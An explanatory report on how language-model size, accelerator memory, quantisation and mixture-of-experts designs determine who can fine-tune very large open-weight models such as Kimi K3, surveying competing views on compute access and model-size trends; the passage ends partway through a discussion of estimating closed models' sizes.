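# Language-model size, accelerator memory, and who can afford to fine-tune the largest models

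## Parameters, memory and fine-tuning explained

Kimi K3 is a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched it in July 2026, and anyone has been able to download it in full since 27 July. It consists of 2.8 trillion learned numbers. The download is 1.56 terabytes (TB), or 1,560 gigabytes (GB), according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. No single AI chip can hold that much. The hardware table in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Nvidia B200 with 192 GB of memory, so storing K3 would take nine B200s, before counting the memory needed to process text.

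Many organisations want to adapt a model by training it further on their own material, which is called fine-tuning. This takes more memory than running the model. Whether a university, a hospital or a small company can fine-tune a model as large as K3 depends on how much memory the work requires, what that memory costs, and whether the model's owner permits it.

### Parameters and precision

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. Training sets their values, starting from roughly random numbers and adjusting them repeatedly until the model's predictions improve. When people download a model, they download these trained parameters.

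Precision is the number of bits that a computer uses to store each parameter. A byte has eight bits, so the memory that the parameters take up follows from one multiplication:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually release models at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB of memory. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the same model needs 35 GB. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) works through this example for Meta's model and compares the result with the 80 GB of memory on the Nvidia H100, a widely used chip. Of the two versions, only the 4-bit one fits on a single H100.

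Quantisation, the step from higher to lower precision, amounts to rounding. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so rounding can change some of the model's answers. To limit these changes, most 4-bit formats store a shared scaling factor with each small group of parameters, which takes additional memory. *Retrieval Augmented Biomedical Question Answering with Weak Question Recovery and Neural Reranking* (2026) describes a system that used one 16-bit factor for every 128 parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that added about 1.1 GB to the 35 GB needed for the 4-bit parameters themselves.

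Measured memory use is somewhat higher than the formula's estimate. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) recorded the peak memory of several models with 70 or 72 billion parameters as they checked statements drawn from patient records.

| Precision | Formula, 70 billion parameters | Measured peak, 70 to 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 140 GB | 141.7 to 146.3 GB |
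| 8 bits | 70 GB | 73.4 to 77.6 GB |
| 4 bits | 35 GB | 41.0 to 43.0 GB |

The excess is proportionally largest at 4 bits. Lazem and Teahan attribute it to the extra data that quantisation requires and to working memory that the software sets aside. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit parameters, and its download is also larger than the formula's estimate, at 1.56 TB rather than 1.4 TB. Scaling factors account for part of the difference. Most of the rest probably comes from keeping the model's most sensitive layers at higher precision, which is common practice.

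### Accelerator memory: capacity and bandwidth

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation. The two main kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which come from Nvidia, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a TPU as a core that specialises in multiplying tables of numbers, attached to a stack of fast memory. A modern GPU fits the same description.

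That fast memory is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. It uses DRAM, the same basic kind of chip as an ordinary computer's main memory, but manufacturers stack the chips vertically and place the stacks right beside the processor. According to lecture slides from Stanford CS149 (2025), each stack has a connection 1,024 bits wide, while an ordinary memory module has 64 data lines. HBM can therefore deliver far more data per second. It is also much more expensive per gigabyte than main memory, which is more expensive than disk. Sail Research, a company that runs models on TPUs, cites third-party estimates that HBM makes up more than 63% of the cost of producing an accelerator.

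Memory capacity, measured in gigabytes, is how much data the memory can hold. Bandwidth, measured in gigabytes or terabytes per second, is how fast the processor can read that data. Accelerators with the same capacity can differ in bandwidth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists 80 GB for both Nvidia's H100 and one version of its A100, but gives the H100 a bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second and the A100 2.0 TB per second. Any model that fits on one therefore fits on the other, but the H100 can generate text from it considerably faster.

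This is because a model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read all the parameters that the model uses. Each token therefore takes at least as long as one complete read of those parameters. The table below gives this minimum time for a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The H100's bandwidth is the published figure, and the other two are round figures for typical desktop equipment.

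| Where the 35 GB of parameters sit | Bandwidth | Time to read them once |
|---|---|---|
| HBM on an H100 | 3.35 TB per second | 0.01 seconds |
| Main memory of a desktop computer | about 0.1 TB per second | 0.35 seconds |
| Fast solid-state disk | about 0.01 TB per second | 3.5 seconds |

A disk can hold a very large model cheaply, but generating a short sentence would take about a minute if the parameters had to be read from disk for every token.

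Faster arithmetic does little to help. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes to read and is used in only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, or one operation per byte. An H100 can perform nearly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so with a single user its processor is idle most of the time. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows this effect with two older models of nearly the same design and size. BERT-Base processes all the tokens of a text together, while GPT-2 generates them one by one. Both needed about the same number of operations on an Intel server processor, but GPT-2 took significantly longer because it had to fetch its parameters again for each token. Operators reduce the problem by processing many requests together, so that each reading of the parameters is used for all of them.

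But each of those requests also takes up memory. A model stores intermediate results for all the text it has processed so far in a key-value cache, which grows with every token. In K3 it grows by about 27 kilobytes per token, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), which describes how the group adapted its software to run the model. K3 accepts texts of up to about a million tokens. A request of that length would need about 28 GB of cache, and under the most common way of dividing a model among GPUs, every GPU would have to hold its own copy.

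The claim that a model "fits" on a chip therefore needs a closer look. Lazem and Teahan's 4-bit models stayed below 48 GB, the capacity of some cheaper GPUs, but they did not run them on such a GPU. *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) reports running a 72-billion-parameter model on one for 24 hours, with ten requests at a time. It cautions that longer texts or more simultaneous users can cause the same setup to run out of memory.

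When a model is too large for one accelerator's memory, engineers divide it among several. LMSYS, for instance, split K3's 93 layers into eight consecutive stages and ran each on its own GPU, of a type with more memory than the B200. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators joined by fast links. That is more than are needed to hold the model, but the parts of a divided model must constantly exchange results, and K3 serves users more efficiently when a large group of chips can do so quickly.

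### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Dense models, including the 70-billion-parameter models above, use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its layers into many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Its total parameters are all those it contains, and its active parameters are those it uses for one token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, with the router choosing 16 of 896 experts, so K3 uses less than 4% of its parameters for any given token.

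Keeping those idle parameters on disk would make the model much slower, because the router chooses experts afresh for every token at every layer, and nobody knows in advance which ones it will need. When a server handles many users at once, almost no experts are idle. If it processes 256 tokens together and the router spreads its choices evenly, about 99% of K3's experts will be used at any one layer.

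Total parameters therefore determine how much memory a model needs, while active parameters have more to do with its speed. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, for example, is a dense model with 14 billion parameters and takes about 28 GB at 16 bits. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts with about 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, puts its size at about 62 GB. Qwen3-30B-A3B thus needs more than twice as much memory as Qwen3-14B, even though it does roughly a fifth of the computation per token.

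People with little HBM can use the program llama.cpp to keep the experts in a computer's main memory and only the parts that every token passes through on the GPU. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) describes this arrangement, a form of offloading, for models too large for the available GPU memory. The experts still occupy memory, and although main memory is cheaper than HBM, using it makes the model run more slowly.

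### Pre-training, fine-tuning and running a model

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text, and its parameters are adjusted whenever the prediction is off. This gives it a broad command of language and general knowledge. Only a small number of organisations can attempt to develop a leading system from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars and says that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs.

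Fine-tuning trains a pre-trained model's parameters further on a much smaller and more specific dataset. One common form uses examples of the desired output. Another, reinforcement learning, has the model produce its own answers and rewards the good ones. Developers fine-tune their own models before release, and other organisations can fine-tune them again afterwards. Inference means running a model to produce output while its parameters stay fixed.

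Anyone can also steer a model without training it, by writing a better prompt, and for many purposes that is enough. It may not be enough for a hospital that wants a model to draft clinical notes the way its own doctors write them. A prompt can include a few sample notes and whatever rules someone has put into words, but much of what makes a note acceptable there (its abbreviations, what it leaves out, how it orders a history) may exist only in the notes themselves. At 500 tokens each, 50,000 notes come to 25 million tokens, about 25 times what K3 can take in at once. Even a smaller selection would occupy memory with every request. Fine-tuning on the notes builds the pattern into the parameters, so the prompt can be short. Bengio and colleagues mention medical note-taking as one use of fine-tuning, along with legal drafting and work in languages that have little written material online. A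 prompt helps even less with those languages, since a page of instructions cannot teach a model a language it has barely been trained on.

### Open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model is a model whose parameters anyone can download. The owner of a closed model keeps the parameters and lets customers use it only through an app or online service, if at all. Moonshot's K3 was closed at first. When it launched on 16 July 2026, people could use it through the company's app and service, but Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves. K3 became open-weight eleven days later, when Moonshot released the parameters.

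Most developers who publish a model's parameters withhold the training data and code, and many attach conditions, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source in the full sense. Willison quotes the licence for K2, K3's predecessor, which requires any business whose product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. K3 has a different licence, also written by Moonshot.

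Some owners of closed models offer fine-tuning as a service, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. The customer uploads training material, the owner trains the model on its own accelerators, and the customer uses the adapted model through the same service without receiving its parameters. The customer needs no hardware, but the owner decides which models can be fine-tuned and which training methods to use. A hospital that has to keep patient records inside its own network may be unable to use such a service. It can instead download K3 and train it in any way the licence allows, if it has access to enough accelerator memory.

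## Four views of what decides who can adapt large models

To fine-tune a model as large as K3, an organisation needs the parameters, enough memory to train them, people who can run the training, and the money to pay for it. Researchers, analysts and company executives disagree about which of these most organisations lack. Most were discussing who gets to do research, how developers choose a model's size, or how far a business should depend on an AI company, rather than fine-tuning itself, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply here. Several also hold parts of more than one view.

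### Large models need clusters, and few organisations have them

In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami and colleagues chart the memory needed to train well-known image and language models against the memory of GPUs at the time. They find that whenever GPU memory increased, researchers designed new models to use it, and conclude that the field has tended to design models to fit on a single chip because splitting a model across several is difficult.

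Splitting a model across chips can be slow, because chips exchange data with one another more slowly than they read their own memory and can spend much of their time waiting. Distributed training also takes skill. Gholami and colleagues consider it difficult to set up outside the largest cloud companies and hard for non-experts to debug. They admit many exceptions, but these come from big companies with dedicated teams that help researchers deploy large models. The exceptions fit the argument fairly well, since they suggest that a research group can get past the memory limit of one chip if somebody else does the engineering. The chart is weaker evidence about cause, because chip makers also add memory when their customers want to train larger models.

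Gholami and colleagues add that model sizes grew far faster than chip memory between 2018 and 2022. If that continues and most researchers keep using one chip, the largest models will move further out of their reach with every generation.

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, call the resulting inequality the "compute divide". They treat an organisation's research output as a function of five inputs: knowledge, skills, materials, equipment and effort. Increasing any one input raises output if the others stay the same. Until about 2012, most AI researchers used the same general-purpose processors, so equipment hardly varied and they competed mainly on ideas. Then the winners of an image-recognition contest showed how well networks trained on GPUs could perform, and equipment began to matter much more. In this model, a university without specialised hardware falls behind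 even when its ideas are just as good. It could get access to that hardware by working with a company, but Ahmed and Wahed find that companies mostly collaborate with elite universities, perhaps because those have the trained scientists that companies want.

Buying the hardware would solve only part of the problem. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, point out that because accelerator memory is limited, anyone training a large model has to divide it, which takes expertise in distributed computing. Hardware also fails during training, and engineers often have to repair the run by hand. Large companies employ people for this, whereas PhD students usually work alone or in small teams. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) describes funding and access to infrastructure, including technical staff, as two barriers that may compound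 each other.

The advantage can also reinforce itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which companies with more computing power build better models, the models attract customers, and the customers' payments finance the next round of hardware. The paper lists high-bandwidth memory among the fixed costs and notes that the richest firms can reserve scarce capacity years ahead.

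Laurie Voss, who works for the AI monitoring company Arize, sees a similar split among businesses. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that Voss thinks a tiny elite of companies, including the coding-tool companies Cursor and Cognition, now train models more than ever, using specialist teams and their own GPU clusters. He thinks everyone else has stopped changing the model and works on the prompts and tools around it.

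Apart from Voss, these writers are mainly concerned with publishing research and building models. Fine-tuning is far cheaper than building a model because it uses less data, but using less data does not reduce the memory required. A computer that trains every parameter of a model has to hold all of them, plus its working records for each one, whether it trains on a thousand examples or a trillion tokens. The argument about memory therefore applies to full fine-tuning with little change, while the argument about total cost is much weaker there. Besiroglu and colleagues themselves describe academics turning to models that industry has trained and released, because these save them computing and engineering. The divide may be narrower for adapting models than for creating them.

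### The rack has replaced the chip

Other writers agree that developers fit models to hardware, but think the relevant hardware is larger than a single chip. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, observe that model sizes often match the limits of a popular node, a server that typically contains eight GPUs. d-Matrix, in *Model sizes are exploding*, extends this to larger systems. It says the first trillion-parameter model arrived before there was suitable equipment to run it, so developers made smaller models for a while, and they are now making larger ones because they have larger pools of memory. d-Matrix designs AI chips and so has an interest in this account, but the arithmetic supports the part about memory pools.

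Nvidia sells racks in which fast links join 72 GPUs. A rack of B200s, with 192 GB each, holds about 13.8 TB, nearly nine times the size of K3's download, which is far too large for one B200. The GPUs can all read their shares of a model at once, so reading the whole model takes no longer than reading one share. The fast links also reduce the waiting that worried Gholami and colleagues.

This group also doubts that models grow steadily. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argued that the leading models shrank after GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and offered four reasons:

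- **Demand from users.** A developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it for every token. When ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought in far more users than expected, it made sense to train a smaller model for longer and save on each reply. Developers could also use a large model's output to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation.
- **A correction to the theory.** The amount of computation in training is roughly the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. An influential formula from 2020 had told developers to favour parameters. A study from 2022, known as Chinchilla, showed that they would do better with fewer parameters and more text.
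- **Reasoning.** Some models write out long reasoning before they answer. If a model produces ten tokens of reasoning for every token that the user sees, a small, fast model becomes more attractive.
- **Synthetic data.** Developers can spend computing power on generating better training text, where they would once have spent it on a larger model.

All four concern the economics of training and running models, and none requires a shortage of memory. As an extreme case, Erdil estimated that 2024 hardware could already run a model of about 100 trillion parameters at around $3,000 per million output tokens, but he doubted that many customers would pay that much. On this view, developers choose a model's size by weighing what a larger model would earn against what it would cost to run, and a single chip's memory is only one influence on that cost. Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking,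 partly because the Chinchilla correction could happen only once and partly because better hardware makes larger models worth running.

Alexander Harrowell, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, gives another explanation for slow growth. Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* reports his finding that the largest models have barely grown since 2021. He believes much of the reason is the rise of agents, models that carry out tasks by using other software. An agent can look up a fact or run a calculation on an ordinary processor, which is cheaper than building a larger model to do the same work on GPUs. Harrowell has also written that no model larger than GPT-4 had appeared since 2023. That is no longer true if Erdil's figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is right, because K3 is larger.

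Harrowell's account is the more encouraging of the two for someone who wants to adapt a model, because he sees midsized open models gaining users and older GPUs staying in service to run them. The argument about racks is less encouraging, because even a model that fits easily in a rack is available only to people with access to one. A university with one eight-GPU server may be no better off than before. Pooled memory counters the claim that models have outgrown the hardware, but it does not settle who owns the pools or what the owners charge.

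### Cheaper methods and shared services have removed most of the barrier

Another way to close the gap is to reduce the memory that fine-tuning needs. Most of the memory in full fine-tuning holds records that the training software keeps for every parameter it may change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter, so the software needs those records only for the adapter. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, also stored the fixed parameters at 4 bits. They fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on a single 48 GB GPU, where full fine-tuning would have needed more than 780 GB. They reported no loss of quality and called the result "a significant shift in accessibility".

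Other researchers have moved part of the work out of HBM. *LazyTrain* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on one 80 GB GPU by also using the computer's main memory and disk. Its stated aim is to let academic labs and smaller organisations run experiments without depending on large shared clusters. The paper also acknowledges that the same savings help people who want to train models for harmful uses.

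These methods still need memory to hold the model. K3's parameters, mostly at 4 bits already, would fill 33 GPUs with 48 GB each, the size that Dettmers and colleagues used. For the largest models, the argument therefore depends more on services that own the hardware and share it among customers.

Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. The customer chooses the data and writes the training algorithm, and Thinking Machines schedules the work, divides the model among GPUs and recovers from failures. Besiroglu and colleagues say academics lack the staff to do these tasks. The customer can move from a small model to a large one by changing one line of code. Because LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged, many customers can train on the same pool of hardware, each with a separate adapter, which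 lowers the price. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the announcement that opened the service to everyone, the available models included Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Early users included a Princeton team that trained models to prove mathematical theorems and a Stanford chemistry group, neither of which had to manage a cluster.

The company has since built its own model, Inkling, to be adapted by customers. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes a strategy of focusing on customisation rather than competing for the best test scores. Thinking Machines concedes that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today" (quoted by Willison), but considers it a good base for customers to build on. The strategy makes sense if customers find a fairly good model trained on their work more useful than a better model without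 that training.

Thinking Machines earns money when people believe this, and its service has limits. By the company's own description, customers choose from its list of models, train adapters rather than the full model, and send their data to its machines, so a hospital that must keep its records in-house cannot use the service. The service's success could also keep memory expensive for people who want to own it, by raising demand for AI chips. Omdia named "increasing democratization of AI fine-tuning" in 2025 as one of the forces driving that demand.

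### The owner's permission matters more than memory

The main argument for putting permission first is that an organisation can rent memory it lacks, but no amount of memory will let it train a closed model if the owner does not allow it. This argument is strongest where the most capable models are closed.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges the owner's choices on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged release, use in an app, use through an online service, downloadable, and fully open. She finds that large companies tend to keep their powerful systems towards the closed end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale, but gives fine-tuning through a service its own level, between sending requests to the model and downloading it. Owners have commercial reasons to stay near the closed end, because rivals can learn from what they release.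 They also have safety reasons, because they cannot monitor what people do with a downloaded model or take it back.

Some business leaders warn companies about relying on closed models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that companies that pay for these models also give away knowledge through their prompts and corrections. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, reports his complaint that AI companies train freely on the open internet but restrict what customers may do with their models. Nadella wants businesses to keep their data and "adapted weights" within a boundary they control, according to Fast Company Middle East. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, makes a similar case. Fireworks AI (2026), which hosts open models for customers, writes, "Building on a closed platform means renting your intelligence."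 All three companies sell an alternative to depending on a single closed model, but they may still be right. Nolan gives an example that is independent of their commercial interests: the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 models in 2026, which led some companies to consider using more than one supplier.

Few scholars argue outright that permission matters more than hardware. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) comes close. It observes that inequality among researchers increasingly concerns access to models and interfaces in addition to ownership of GPUs, but it does not rank one above the other. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) finds closed models generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or interprets models, but warns that open-weight models can require a lot of computing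 power and expertise. Solaiman and colleagues make the more general point that a developer can release a model to everyone and many researchers will still be unable to use it.

Open weights do not end dependence on owners either. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that nobody can guarantee a developer will release its next model on the same terms, or at all. An organisation could keep fine-tuning the version it has, but that model would become outdated. The organisation also could not rebuild it with different training data or a different design unless the developer had released much more than the parameters.

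OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which supports the argument, but the company's explanation weakens it. In the email that Sawers quotes, OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions so well that fewer customers need fine-tuning, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. If that is true, customers lose little when an owner withholds permission. All the other obstacles would matter less too, because an organisation that can get what it wants from a prompt does not need a cluster or an adapter. The explanation is most plausible for format and style. It is less plausible for a language that the model barely knows, or for researchers who need to change a model to study it.

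### The questions that divide them

Adapting a large model requires permission, memory, skill and money, and the four views differ on which of these is the first limit people reach. The answer may differ between a hospital that wants to adapt a 14-billion-parameter model and a university that wants to adapt K3. It depends on eight questions, which the following sections discuss in order.

1. **How large have models become since 2018?** Gholami and colleagues reason from years of very fast growth, and Erdil and Harrowell from the years after it.
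2. **Are models still outgrowing accelerator memory?** The result may depend on whether one counts the memory of a chip or of a rack.
3. **Why is accelerator memory expensive, and why does it grow slowly?** If it stays scarce, larger pools mainly benefit those who can already afford them.
4. **How much memory does fine-tuning need?** The answer for full fine-tuning is very different from the answer for an adapter, and for K3 even the smaller figure is large.
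5. **What do the cheaper methods give up?** Tinker and QLoRA both rely on adapters. If adapters learn less than full fine-tuning does, these methods give people access to something less valuable.
6. **What does fine-tuning cost, and who can pay?** A shared service may bring the price within a university's budget without making the hardware any cheaper.
7. **Who controls access to models and hardware?** Owners of models can refuse permission, but so can governments, and cloud companies decide who gets scarce GPUs.
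8. **How might all this change by 2031?** Erdil expected growth to resume, and each side's case depends on whether memory, prices and the release of open models keep up with it.

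## How large models have become since 2018

OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters in 2018, and Kimi K3 has about 24,000 times as many. Most of that growth happened in the first three years. By the middle of 2021, researchers had built a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, and K3 is only 1.6 times as large. Between those two models, the models that most people used shrank for a while and then grew again.

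### Published, reported and estimated sizes

Developers of open-weight models publish the models' sizes, which anyone can check against the download. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, found that the files of K2, K3's predecessor, total 958.52 GB, about what a trillion parameters occupy at 8 bits each. Most owners of closed models don't publish sizes. In the table below, "published" means the developer or its chief executive gave the figure, "reported" means it comes from press and industry accounts, and "estimated" means outsiders inferred it from the model's behaviour.

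| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters, where known | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (OpenAI) | June 2018 | 117 million | all | Published |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | all | Published |
| Switch Transformer (Google) | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | – | Published |
| Wu Dao 2.0 (Beijing Academy of AI) | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | – | Published |
| GLaM (Google) | December 2021 | 1.2 trillion | 97 billion | Published |
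| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | – | Reported |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | about 200 billion | – | Estimated |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | all | Published |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Published |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3 trillion | – | Published |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Published |
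| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | – | Published |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion | – | Estimated |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Published |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | Published |

Total parameters, which determine how much storage a model needs, have grown far more than active parameters, which largely determine the computation per token. K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses fewer per token than GPT-3 does. Llama 3.1 405B does about four times as much computation per token as K3.

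About 97% of K3's parameters are in its experts. Moonshot AI lists 93 layers, one dense and 92 with 896 experts each. Based on the dimensions on the model card, each expert has about 33 million parameters, which makes about 2.7 trillion across all the experts. Each of the 92 layers also has two shared experts, which run for every token alongside those the router picks. Moonshot roughly tripled both the total and active parameter counts from K2 to K3 within a year. K3 also processes images, using a separate component of 401 million parameters.

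K3 was the largest open-weight model when Moonshot released it, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open AI model* names DeepSeek V4 Pro, a little over half K3's size, as the nearest open competitor at the time. In the same month, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, and promised to release its weights. No open-weight model larger than K3 seems to have appeared by December 2026. The French company Mistral trained its biggest release of the autumn, a trillion-parameter model, in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026). Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) confirmed the release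 of the weights at the end of October.

Elon Musk has been unusually open about model size for an owner of closed models. He told investors in November 2025 that xAI was training Grok 5 with 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. His figures for xAI's models count as disclosures because he runs the company, though nobody outside can check them. The 6 trillion figure is still a plan. Anna (2026), in *What Is Grok 5?*, a post on the blog of the AI vendor CometAPI, reported that Musk was promising the model before the end of 2026. Musk has also given sizes for Anthropic's models, but he is a competitor and Anthropic has not confirmed them.

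### Why models shrank in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size either. Erdil uses the widely reported figure of 1.8 trillion parameters, and he argued in December 2024 that GPT-4's successors were several times smaller. He calculated that models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by then if they had kept growing at their earlier pace after GPT-3.

His strongest evidence came from open models. The two best at the time were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both are dense models that did better overall on benchmarks than the original GPT-4.

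For closed models he relied on speed and price. To write each token, the chips have to read every active parameter. A company can make a large model faster by spreading it over more chips, but then each token costs more. A model that is both faster and cheaper than another is therefore probably smaller.

| Model | Output tokens per second for one user | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
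| GPT-4 | – | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Erdil estimated model sizes from these figures by modeling the cost of running GPT-4, and hypothetical smaller versions of it, on Nvidia H200 GPUs at $3 an hour. GPT-4o's speed and price matched a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters. He thought this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's size was harder to estimate. At its speed and price, Anthropic might just have covered the cost of running a model as large as GPT-4, but only if it had tuned its system very well and made no profit. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost and guessed 400 billion parameters.

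A model's speed and price are better evidence of its active parameters than of its total. A scaled-down copy of GPT-4 would have the same ratio of active to total parameters as GPT-4. If OpenAI instead gave GPT-4o more experts and used a smaller share of them for each token, its total could be much higher at the same speed. Kimi K2, for instance, uses 32 billion parameters per token but has a trillion in total.

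The jump in demand is the easiest of Erdil's causes to quantify. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for every token, and running the model takes about two. Once a model has processed more than three times as many tokens for its users as it was trained on, running it has taken more computation than training it. The Chinchilla correction, which Erdil counts as a separate cause, had already moved developers towards more text, at about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model. Heavy use makes it worth training on even more. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion, so the training computation grew more than seven-fold while the model stayed the same size.

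Erdil also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models. If so, the companies were selling smaller models than before but also had larger ones.

The last two of Erdil's four causes, reasoning and synthetic data, concern where developers use computation. Companies used to consider a model fast enough if it kept up with a human reader, but a model that reasons at length before answering (test-time compute) has to be much faster. Erdil compares synthetic data to the games of Go that DeepMind's AlphaGo produced and then learned from. A developer who generates training text this way can keep to the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters while using far more computation per token.

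Most of these pressures affect the number of active parameters much more than the total. A company that wants cheap, fast replies can keep the active count low and still add experts, if it has enough memory to hold them. DeepSeek and Moonshot have done this since the end of 2024, which let open-weight models grow again without becoming slow.

### Estimating closed models from what they know

Another way to estimate the size of a closed model is to ask it obscure questions. A model can often work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it must have stored a fact such as the year a small town in Maine was founded. Earlier research suggests that models store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, based an estimate on this idea in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026).

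Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The easiest ask for things like the capital of Norway, and the hardest concern little-known computer scientists, rivers and mountains. He sorted them with a ladder of six reference models, from half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro: a question belongs to the lowest tier whose reference model can answer it, and the seventh tier holds those that none of the six could answer. He then put the questions to open-weight models of known size and fitted a straight line:

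accuracy = α × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + β

To estimate a closed model, he measured its accuracy and solved for the number of parameters:

parameters in billions = 10^((accuracy − β) ÷ α)

In the current version of the paper, α is 0.159 and β is 0.242, so a model ten times larger scores about 16 percentage points higher. GPT-5.5 scores 82.6%, which gives an estimated size of about 10^3.67 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion. Because accuracy is in the exponent, one extra percentage point raises the estimate by about 16%, and five points double it.

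The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread widely online. In *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found two serious problems.

The first was in Li's scoring, which subtracted a point for every wrong answer to discourage guessing. Small models guess a lot, so their scores on the hard tiers should have been negative. Li wrote in the paper that he had left negative scores alone, but his code raised them to zero. This "flooring" lifted the average score of models with fewer than a billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05, and that of models above 500 billion only from 0.51 to 0.57. It made the fitted line much flatter, so a lead of ten percentage points implied a model nearly five times as large, instead of a little more than twice as large.

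The other problem was faulty questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, and most of those were hard questions. For example, the expected answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in was "Greenland", though Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. A quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two well-cited people.

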